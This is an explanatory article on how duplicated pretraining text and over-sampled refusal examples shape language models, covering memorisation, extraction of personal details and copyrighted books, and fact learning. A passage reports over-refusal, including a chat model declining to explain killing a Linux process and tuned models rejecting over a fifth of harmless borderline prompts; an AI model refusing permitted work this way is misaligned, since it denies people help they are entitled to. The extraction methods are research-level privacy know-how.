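# Repeated pretraining data and over-sampled refusal data: effects on language model behaviour

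## How the frequency of training examples affects what a model learns

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training on a very large collection of written examples. In any such collection, some passages occur once and others thousands of times, and some kinds of response are far more common in the training examples than in the conversations the finished model will have. Both kinds of unevenness affect the model's behaviour. It can recite a web page that appeared many times in its training text, and it can refuse a harmless question because its training included many refusals of questions that looked similar.

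### The stages of training

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training penalises poor predictions using the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows in the training text. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is calculated the same way whether the text is true or false.

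An algorithm called gradient descent then adjusts the weights. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each weight were increased slightly on its own, and the algorithm moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge corpus of web pages, books and code. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the corpus for Meta's Llama 4 models at up to 40 trillion tokens. A pretrained model continues text well but answers questions badly. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of a pretrained model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

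Alignment tuning trains a pretrained model to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them. They use the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining but apply it only to the response tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The step size is also smaller, usually a tenth to a hundredth of that in pretraining, according to Lambert.

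Training from human preferences typically follows. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), grades the language model's own responses as a whole instead of giving it text to imitate.

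Refusal data enters during alignment tuning. It consists of examples that pair a request, usually a harmful one, with a response that declines it.

### Why an example that occurs n times counts n times

Training lowers the average loss over all examples, and copies enter that average like any other examples. Suppose a corpus contains k distinct examples and example i occurs nᵢ times. Write gᵢ for the gradient that example i produces at the current weights. The average gradient is

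g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + nₖgₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

A page with 50 copies therefore pulls on the weights fifty times as hard as a page with one.

A toy case shows how much this can matter. Imagine a model that has to complete "The library opens at" and can choose only "nine" or "ten", with a probability of 0.5 for each at the start. Three people have written web pages about the library. Two of them wrote "ten" and one wrote "nine", but other sites have copied the "nine" page, so that it now occurs eight times. Language models turn a score for each token into a probability, and the gradient on a token's score works out as its current probability, minus 1 if that token is the correct one. Each "nine" page thus contributes 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to the gradient on the score for "nine", and each "ten" page contributes +0.5. The average is

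(8 × −0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 10 = −0.3

Because the average gradient is negative, gradient descent raises the score for "nine". Without the seven extra copies, the average is (−0.5 + 2 × 0.5) / 3, or about +0.17, so the score goes down. The three original pages are the same in both cases, so the copying alone reverses the direction of learning. If training continues until the gradient reaches zero, the model's probability for "nine" equals the share of "nine" in the data set, which is 0.8 with the copies and one third without them.

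In real training, copies arrive at different times, and each one produces a smaller gradient as the model gets better at predicting it. Once "nine" has a probability of 0.99, another copy contributes only −0.01 to the gradient. The hundredth copy moves the weights much less than the first but takes just as much computing time.

Training on ten copies of one page also differs from training on ten separate pages that agree. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the difference for linear regression, a much simpler learner than a language model. The training data combines a set of unique examples with a set in which every example occurs r times. If Cᵤ and C_d summarise the observed features of the unique and the repeated examples, the fit depends on Cᵤ + rC_d, so the repeated examples carry weight r. But the error in the fit also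 depends on Cᵤ + r²C_d. The extra factor of r appears because all copies of an example share the same noise, which adds up, while the noise in separate examples partly cancels.

Developers can get the effect of duplicating an example without copying it. *SoftDedup* (2024) notes that they can change the example's weight in the loss or the probability of sampling it, and either change can give one document as much influence as three copies. The same applies to the reward model, because it trains on an average over comparisons.

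The repeat count, R, is the number of times the same document occurs in training, while the repeated share is the fraction of all training tokens that repeated documents take up. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) often used a repeated share of 10%. That could mean text amounting to 1% of the training tokens, repeated 10 times, or text amounting to 0.01%, repeated 1,000 times. In both cases the repeated text has a tenth of the weight in the average training loss, but in the second case that weight is concentrated on a hundredth as much text.

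### What counts as a copy

Software can find exact duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each document and looking for matches. Near duplicates differ in a few tokens. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found no exact duplicates in C4, a widely used web corpus, but they found clusters of pages from a reverse phone lookup site that used the same template with different phone numbers.

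Semantic duplicates are documents that have the same meaning but use different words or languages. Whether they act as copies depends on the model. In the formula above, two documents add up like copies if they produce the same gradient. Kazdan and colleagues tested this directly by making altered versions of 1,000 educational web pages, some with swapped characters, missing words or odd capital letters, and others translated into Chinese, French or German. They then computed the gradients of the originals and the altered versions in models of varying ability. In weak models, the gradients depended mostly on surface features such as the language, and those of a page and its translation could be no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, a page and its translation had clearly similar gradients.

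So the count nᵢ depends partly on the model. Kazdan and colleagues estimate that n documents drawn from K distinct contents are equivalent to about n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K) independent documents, where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the gradients are for two versions of the same content. A million documents that cover 100,000 contents would be equivalent to about 500,000 independent documents if ρ were 0.1, and about 91,000 if ρ were 1. The gradient measurements are direct evidence for the rise in ρ. The consequences for training are less certain, because the team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates and used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute.

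### Where repetition comes from

Much of the repetition in pretraining data comes from the web itself. For Olmo 3, an open model, the Allen Institute for AI removed 66% of documents as exact copies, then 24% of the remaining 12.7 billion as near duplicates (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Models were trained on older corpora with far more duplicates left in. Elazar and colleagues found that about half the documents in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus, were duplicates. The most frequent document in another corpus, OSCAR, was a notice about registering before logging in, which appeared 1.8 million times.

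Deduplication leaves a lot of repeated text in a corpus, mainly because it usually compares whole documents. If two different articles have the same footer, the footer stays in both. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured the repetition that remained in a corpus after near-duplicate removal. They split the text into lines and counted how often each line occurred across the corpus. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2% of the text by length, and lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1%. In the samples they inspected, the most frequent pieces were largely page templates, navigation menus, advertisements, and copyright and licence statements. Pieces with few copies were more varied and included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and passages shared by different versions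 of a document.

Some repetition is deliberate. More than 60% of the documents in The Pile, another public corpus, are duplicates, which Elazar and colleagues attribute to its builders oversampling certain sources. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* why developers still repeat data. Larger models need more training tokens, and developers can find additional general web text fairly easily, but good code, mathematics, encyclopaedia articles and medical text are scarce. Their share of the mixture shrinks as the total grows unless developers use them more than once. If a scarce subset equals one twentieth of the token budget, four passes over it make up one fifth of training.

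Deduplication can also be combined with weighted sampling. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a European Portuguese corpus that keeps one document from each cluster of near duplicates and gives it a sampling weight that rises with the size of the cluster. The weight is capped for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. This approach assumes that moderate copying is a sign that people found the content worth copying, which is plausible, though a popular error would get the same boost.

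In alignment tuning, developers add refusals in bulk. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, reproduce a common recipe with 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Refusals are then just under 5% of the examples. That may sound modest, but over-sampling means giving one kind of example a larger share of training than its share of the requests the model will meet. If one real request in a thousand were harmful, 5% would be nearly fifty times too many. (It might still be a sensible choice, since a harmful answer can cost much more than an unhelpful one.)

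Loss weights can shift the balance between refusal and harmless examples further. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) weights refusal examples by α and harmless ones by 1 − α in the safety-tuning loss. By that formula, at α = 0.9, 1,000 refusals would count as much as 9,000 in an equally weighted mixture.

### Repeated pairs and repeated responses

When a document is duplicated in the training data, the model repeatedly trains on the same context followed by the same continuation, so it can lower its loss by storing that pair in its weights. This is called memorisation. Researchers usually test for it by giving a model the start of a training passage and checking whether it continues the passage word for word. It is more likely to do so the more often the passage is repeated in the training data.

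In refusal data, by contrast, the prompts vary but the responses hardly do. One comparison method in *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trains the model for four passes on about 700 harmful prompts per category, with no ordinary examples mixed in, and takes every response from one shared pool of refusal templates. Even individually written refusals are often similar. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) examined a sample from a well-known safety-tuning set and found that most refusals open with a stock phrase before giving a reason. This opening strongly affects the rest of the response because a model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a response that begins with an apology will probably go on to decline.

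The count-weighted average suggests why repeating one document teaches a model something different from training it on many prompts with the same refusal. Each example's gradient can be treated as the sum of a part it shares with the other examples and a part specific to it. With 1,000 copies of one document, both parts add up a thousandfold, including the part that favours the document's exact wording. With 1,000 different prompts and one response, the shared part, which favours refusing, also adds up a thousandfold, but the specific parts point in many directions. If the specific parts were unrelated and similar in size, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of examples, to about 32 times the size of one. This is an idealisation, because harmful prompts do resemble one another, but it shows why training on refusals favours a broad rule about when to refuse over a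 list of forbidden questions.

Web boilerplate has features of both repeated documents and refusals. A licence notice at the foot of thousands of unrelated pages is like a refusal in that the same text follows many different contexts. Once the notice has begun, though, each word follows the same words every time, as in a repeated document.

The same refusal examples can fit more than one broad rule. "Decline if the request would cause harm" fits the refusal data, but a rule that reacts to violent vocabulary may fit most of it too. Lambert reproduces a reply in which an early chat model, asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being".

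Declining a harmless request in this way is a false refusal, also called over-refusal, exaggerated safety or false rejection. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, like the one about the Linux process, are borderline prompts, and Lu and colleagues found that their tuned models rejected more than a fifth of them. Lambert points out that, along with refusal data, the hidden instructions a company gives its chatbot contributed to the well-known cases of 2023, and that such refusals have become less prominent since then as developers have narrowed the range of requests they want their models to decline.

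## How repeated passages become memorised word for word

When a prompt can make a model reproduce a passage that it has memorised, researchers call this extractable memorisation.

### Testing for memorisation

The standard test for memorisation starts with a sequence from the training data, often 100 tokens long. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix), lets it generate 50 more, and compares them with the real continuation (the suffix). If all 50 match, the sequence counts as extractable. More generally, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model produces s when given p. For example, if the training data includes "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My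 phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

The result depends on how the model picks its tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same text and the test has a yes-or-no answer. Chatbots usually draw each token at random according to its probability, and then it makes more sense to ask how often the passage would come out. For a 50-token suffix, that probability is the product of the token probabilities, each calculated with all the earlier tokens in place:

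P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Researchers can compute this probability in one pass over the known text, without generating anything. The product of the token probabilities is small unless almost every token is nearly certain. If each token has a probability of 0.8, the model produces the suffix about once in 70,000 attempts. At 0.9 it does so about once in 190 attempts, and at 0.99 about three times in five. A common threshold for counting a sequence as extracted is a probability of 0.1%, or one in 1,000 attempts.

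Exact matching misses copies with trivial differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights. Given the prefix, the model produces the exact suffix about one time in seven. Greedy decoding never produces it, because at some point the most probable next token belongs to a slightly different wording. If every version within five token edits of the original counts as a match, the probability of a match is at least 72%.

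The choice of test can change the measured amount of memorisation fourfold. Cooper and colleagues applied both ways of decoding and both standards of matching to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| | Exact match | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

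A match can also occur without memorisation, since some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the same model passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and passages from entries written after its training ended. With suffixes of only 10 tokens, it exactly completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the unseen ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A short match is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless researchers compare it with matches on similar text that the model never saw.

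### How memorisation grows with the number of copies

The early evidence for the effect of repetition comes from an experiment by Carlini and colleagues. They tested the GPT-Neo family of open models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on The Pile, the corpus used to train them. A random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated text, so they sorted sequences into buckets by how often they occurred, from 2 to about 900 times. From each bucket they drew 1,000 sequences of a given length and checked whether the model produced the last 50 tokens exactly.

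The share of extractable sequences rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 5 to 50 copies adds roughly as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. This pattern is consistent with later copies producing smaller gradients.

Model size and prompt length had similar log-linear effects. A model with ten times as many parameters memorised 19 percentage points more of the sample. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. A longer prompt can therefore extract text that a shorter one does not, so failing to extract a passage does not prove that it is absent from the weights.

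These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-represented repeated text in the sample. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of The Pile as a whole. To check that the models weren't completing passages merely because the text was predictable, they also gave the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sample, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

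Counting naturally occurring copies is an imperfect way to measure the effect of repetition, because frequent passages also differ from rare ones in other ways. A repeat of the analysis on another model family, T5, found that passages occurring 138 to 158 times were memorised more often than those occurring 159 to 196 times. Most passages in the less frequent group were mainly blank space, which is easy to predict.

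Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by setting the counts themselves. They took book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts, and randomly assigned each to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. They first removed training documents that already matched these texts. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, along with control models trained without the inserted texts. Because the counts were assigned at random, differences between the groups must come from the number of copies.

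Even a few copies of a passage affected the models. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages with 4 copies had a measurably lower loss than passages with none, although a word-for-word test showed no difference until 16 copies. On several question sets, a single copy of a test question raised the models' accuracy on it. Models rarely recite a passage exactly after so few copies. Carlini and colleagues also found this rare, but it did occur in their data. Larger models need fewer copies to memorise a passage, so a number that was harmless in a small model may not be in a large one.

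The gap between 4 and 16 copies follows from the product formula. A few copies can raise the average token probability from, say, 0.6 to 0.8, which lowers the loss noticeably but leaves exact recitation almost impossible. Once the average passes about 0.9, small further gains make recitation much more likely.

*Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, by Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), tracks how models memorise strings of random letters when trained on them repeatedly. A model can predict such strings only by guessing or by memorising. Accuracy first rose to the level of a random guess and stayed there while the models learned which letters the string contained. In two of the models, this phase lasted until about the eighth pass. Accuracy then climbed again as the models learned which letter belonged at each position. They learned the positions in no particular order, so a model could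 have learned much of a string before it could recite any long stretch of it. With more repetitions, the models also needed a shorter prefix to recall the next letter.

Memorisation depends on more than the number of copies. In *Hubble*, the models trained on 500 billion tokens received the same insertions as those trained on 100 billion, yet on nearly every test their memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies. In the larger corpus, the same number of copies makes up a fifth as large a share of the text, and more unrelated text separates them. Because the experiment changes both the share and the spacing, it cannot show which matters more.

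Timing also had a large effect. Wei and colleagues trained more 1-billion-parameter models, each with all the insertions in one part of the run. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one that received them in the last quarter had memorised more than a model that received them throughout. Speicher and colleagues saw similar forgetting when they trained models on one random string after another. Each update for new text changes weights that also support older text, so a passage fades unless further copies restore it. Widely copied web text is especially persistent because its copies are scattered across the whole run.

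### How much a model can store

A model's weights can hold only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small GPT-style models on data with no general patterns to learn. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn uniformly at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another.

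If a model gives a sequence the probability q, anyone who has the model can use a suitable code to store that sequence in −log₂ q bits. The saving compared with the 704 bits needed without the model is the amount of information about the sequence in the weights. The total saving across the data set grew as the researchers added sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits. Training at 32-bit precision instead of 16-bit raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

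Ordinary text is harder to analyse because a model can predict much of it from general knowledge. A model that correctly completes a sum may have learned arithmetic and never have seen that sum. Morris and colleagues therefore bring in a reference model, usually a larger one trained on much more data, to represent what a good model could predict without special exposure to the passage. They define unintended memorisation of a passage x as

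−log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ max(p_ref(x), p_model(x))

The first term is the number of bits needed to store the passage using only the reference model. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the number needed when the trained model is also available. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model alone and 30 with both models, the trained model holds 170 bits specific to that passage. If the trained model predicts the passage no better than the reference model does, the unintended memorisation is zero. Anything else the trained model has learned about the passage counts as generalisation.

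For a model with 1 billion parameters, the estimate gives a capacity of 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. If ordinary English takes about 4 bits per token to encode with a good reference model, that is enough to hold 900 million tokens word for word. On the same assumption, a training run of 100 billion tokens contains about 400 billion bits, so the model could memorise less than 1% of it even if it used its weights for nothing else. But a 50-token passage needs only 200 bits, or one 18-millionth of the capacity, and a novel of 130,000 tokens needs about one 7,000th. The model therefore always has room for any particular passage, and which passages it memorises depends heavily on repetition.

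The example goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most about 20 million parameters. When they also trained models on real text, unintended memorisation grew until the data exceeded the models' capacity. It then fell, and the models became better at predicting unseen text. One explanation is that a model that can no longer store every passage separately has to rely on patterns that many passages share.

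The same experiments led to a dispute about what extraction proves. Morris and colleagues had removed all duplicates from their text, and as the data set grew, the extraction rate for training passages fell to almost exactly that for unseen passages. They argue that a model can produce a passage without having memorised it. Cooper and colleagues answer that extraction is good evidence of memorisation when the model gives the passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text. The two groups disagree less than they seem to. A passage that occurs once in a very large data set may well be extractable only because it is predictable, but we can infer little from this about a passage that occurs hundreds of times.

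### Near duplicates

Near duplicates of a passage can also reinforce one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much each near duplicate contributes. They generated artificial sequences of 100 tokens and added some of them, along with altered versions, to the data used to further train four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They then tested how reliably the models' token probabilities distinguished the inserted sequences from similar ones held back from training. Finally, they repeated the training with exact copies to find how many produced the same effect. If ten near duplicates work as well as six exact copies, each near duplicate counts as 0.6 of an exact copy.

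A near duplicate with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, it still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much. Inserting tokens had even less effect than replacing them. When the researchers put a random token after every 20 tokens of the original, the figure for one model was 0.83. The models could evidently link fragments of a sequence across irrelevant material.

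Shared wording accounted for most of the effect. Replacing tokens with words that preserved the meaning led to only slightly more memorisation than replacing them with random words. This need not conflict with the gradient measurements by Kazdan and colleagues, since the four models here may be too small to recognise semantic duplicates. Learning a fact also differs from memorising its exact wording. Models that Wei and colleagues trained on differently worded versions of the same biography could still supply the personal details. At high counts, the larger model was better at supplying them from the name alone when trained on reworded versions than when trained on exact copies.

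Near duplicates are very common in real corpora. In SlimPajama, a corpus whose builders had already removed duplicate documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 near duplicates within 10 token edits. At 0.6 to 0.8 of a copy each, these would add the equivalent of 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), an earlier paper by the same team, found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences the team collected from The Pile had at least one near duplicate with no more than four replaced tokens. The copy counts used by Carlini and colleagues are therefore too low for many sequences. Their general finding still holds, because memorisation also rose with the number of copies in the random insertions in *Hubble*, but a passage they list with ten copies may have had the effect of twenty.

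### The effect of the training objective

Repetition works differently when the model does not always predict text from left to right. In fill-in-the-middle training, which developers use for tasks such as completing code, software cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, then moves the middle after the end. The model therefore learns to predict the middle from the text on both sides.

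von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models of 3 billion parameters on the same data, one from left to right and the other partly with fill-in-the-middle. Both performed almost equally well on ordinary benchmarks. The data included book excerpts that occurred between 1 and 128 times, and the fill-in-the-middle version cut each copy at different points. The researchers then gave both models 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability of the next 32.

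At the 0.1% threshold, 3,279 passages were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model. The left-to-right model memorised more at low and moderate numbers of copies, but its memorisation levelled off as copies increased. The fill-in-the-middle model's memorisation rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies and overtook the left-to-right model's by 128 copies. It needed more copies to catch up on longer passages. A likely reason for these differences is that left-to-right copies all train the same predictions in the same order, which soon makes long exact continuations very probable, whereas copies with different cuts spread the learning over many partial views of the passage. In the fill-in-the-middle model, replacing the text before the gap with unrelated text almost eliminated recall, while replacing the text after the gap reduced it much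 less.

An older comparison by Carlini and colleagues suggests a larger difference for models trained only to fill in missing tokens. A T5 model trained this way had memorised 3.5% of sequences that occurred 100 times, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size had memorised 53.6%. The two models had different training data and needed different tests, so the training objective may not explain the whole gap.

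### Personal information

Memorisation becomes a privacy problem when the repeated text contains facts about a person. Wei and colleagues inserted artificial biographies into the training data, with details such as birthplace, university, date of birth and email address, and tested how well someone could recover a missing detail from the model. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied the missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. The greatest risk is therefore that someone who already has part of a record, for example from a data leak, can complete it.

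The team also tested whether information could be extracted indirectly. They inserted conversations under random usernames and later asked the model which of ten usernames matched a description of a person. For conversations with 64 copies, the best method was right 34% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A model could also memorise one kind of fact from a biography and miss another. It may therefore have memorised other details about people even if a test recovers none of their email addresses.

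### Books and copyright

For copyright, how much of a particular work a model has memorised matters more than the average amount of memorisation. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta used in training its Llama models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, and at each step gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability of the next 50. They counted text as memorised if it fell within at least one 50-token continuation with a probability of 0.1% or more.

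Most models had memorised very little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random sequences from Books3, but it had memorised about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. It had memorised less than 0.5% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. The researchers got the model to generate nearly the whole *Harry Potter* book from just its opening words, with only small differences.

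Repetition probably explains much of this variation. Popular books circulate in several editions, and websites quote them at length. The clearest evidence is Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books. It could complete only a few passages from one such book, all widely copied quotations, including lines from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. But popularity cannot be the only cause. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, while two other models of similar size had memorised 4% and 6%. How many times each developer trained on the book is unknown, and other training choices may also differ.

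The latest measurements distinguish what a model has memorised from what a user could realistically extract. Cooper and colleagues compared four books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after its training ended. They set the threshold for memorisation in each older book at the highest probability the model gave to any original passage in the newer one. These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because even a good model almost never produces 50 tokens of unseen prose word for word. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% with small differences allowed. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a user making a thousand attempts per second would, on average, need longer than the age of the universe to extract a passage. The researchers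 therefore propose to call text extractable only if its probability exceeds the threshold and a user could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts.

The distinction matters in court. Authors who sue AI companies often describe models as machines full of copied books, while the companies say models contain only statistical patterns. Cooper and colleagues argue that the measurements support neither description in general. A model that holds most of a novel might itself count as a copy of it, even if few users see the text. This is a particular risk for developers who let others download the weights. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work. But memorisation varies so much between books that a single lawsuit on behalf of all authors may be hard to sustain.

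Early court rulings on language models and copyright differ. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges in two US cases held that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the plaintiffs had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. A German court found that both memorised text in a model's weights and its reproduction can infringe copyright. That decision was under appeal in January 2026. Ahmed and colleagues recovered long passages of some in-copyright books from commercial models, but most of their attempts yielded little.

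## How over-represented facts and themes shape a model's answers

A model that can recite a passage word for word may be unable to answer questions about it. Researchers therefore count a fact as learned only if the model can answer differently worded questions about it.

### Testing knowledge with invented facts

Real facts make poor test material because nobody knows exactly where they appeared in a model's training data. A model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page with the same question. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *FICTIONALQA* by inventing the facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 100 premises for fictional events, expanded each into a fact sheet of people, places and other details, and then wrote documents about each event in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopaedia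 entries. It also wrote questions, and the team kept only those that GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the document. They then trained several open models further on a mixture of 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text.

In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that covered two thirds of a set of events. Its accuracy on four-option questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. But accuracy on questions about the events left out of the documents rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, so only about half a percentage point of the gain was specific to the events in the training data.

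Flaws in the questions explain some of this. Many wrong options were easy to rule out, and one stray phrase, "Western and Eastern", appeared as an option in almost a third of the questions. The model had initially chosen it in more than a quarter of the questions that it later got right. A model can improve on such a test by learning what a plausible answer looks like, without learning anything about the events. The result is a reason for caution about multiple-choice tests of knowledge in general, because most have no comparison group of facts that the model cannot have seen.

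The team also trained models on the fact sheets instead of the documents. These models soon fitted the sheets almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. Because there were far fewer sheets than documents, each sheet also came up more often, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of format from that of repetition.

### Exact repeats and varied wordings

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) isolated the effect of wording. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. They pretrained a small model on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half.

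A model trained on one biography per person, repeated hundreds of times, could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with the same model and training settings when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Varying the sentence order helped more than varying the wording. Five wordings in a fixed order gave 41%, while the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

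To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the employer's name was due. The model had learned to produce the employer after a particular birth date, city, university and subject, and had not linked it to the person. A question that gives only the name therefore lacks the cues the model needs. In the model trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could identify nearly all six facts as soon as the name had appeared. Shuffling the sentences makes the preceding facts unreliable cues, which leaves the name as the only reliable one.

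Not every fact needs its own paraphrases, however. When some people had varied biographies, the model also became better at answering questions about people who had only one biography. A single biography per person was also enough for 86.6% accuracy when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. Still, when a fact appears only in one text that is copied many times, the copies may make the model much better at reciting the text while adding very little to its knowledge.

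### Document counts and factual accuracy

In real corpora, a fact that occurs in more documents usually also occurs in more wordings. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. These counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 such documents, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

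BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of general-knowledge questions that had 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had 10,000. This is a correlation, and questions about obscure subjects might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues tested that explanation in two ways. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not inherently harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those with few, which the model had mostly got wrong the first time. The retraining is the better evidence that the documents cause the knowledge, but it compares many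 documents with none, so it is weaker evidence about the difference between, say, 100 and 1,000.

Larger models answer questions about rare facts more accurately, but newer models do not seem to do better than older ones of the same size. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions graded by obscurity. Among 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Release date made no measurable difference, even though reasoning ability at a given size has improved quickly. Li argues that a model can derive the answer to a reasoning problem but has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a minor museum opened. These results are also correlational, since Li compared existing models.

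A developer can also add rare facts to the prompt when a user asks a question. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to each prompt, accuracy rose for both common and rare facts, and it rose most for the rare ones.

### Knowledge thresholds

A smooth average can hide that a model learns some things completely and others not at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text in controlled proportions, varying the wording and sentence order each time a biography appeared. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when their biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text, and accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. Longer training did not make up for a low share, as accuracy at 20% was still near zero after the model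 had seen each biography about 3,000 times. With 1.28 million biographies, a 410-million-parameter model went from near-zero accuracy at a 30% share to 80% accuracy at a 40% share.

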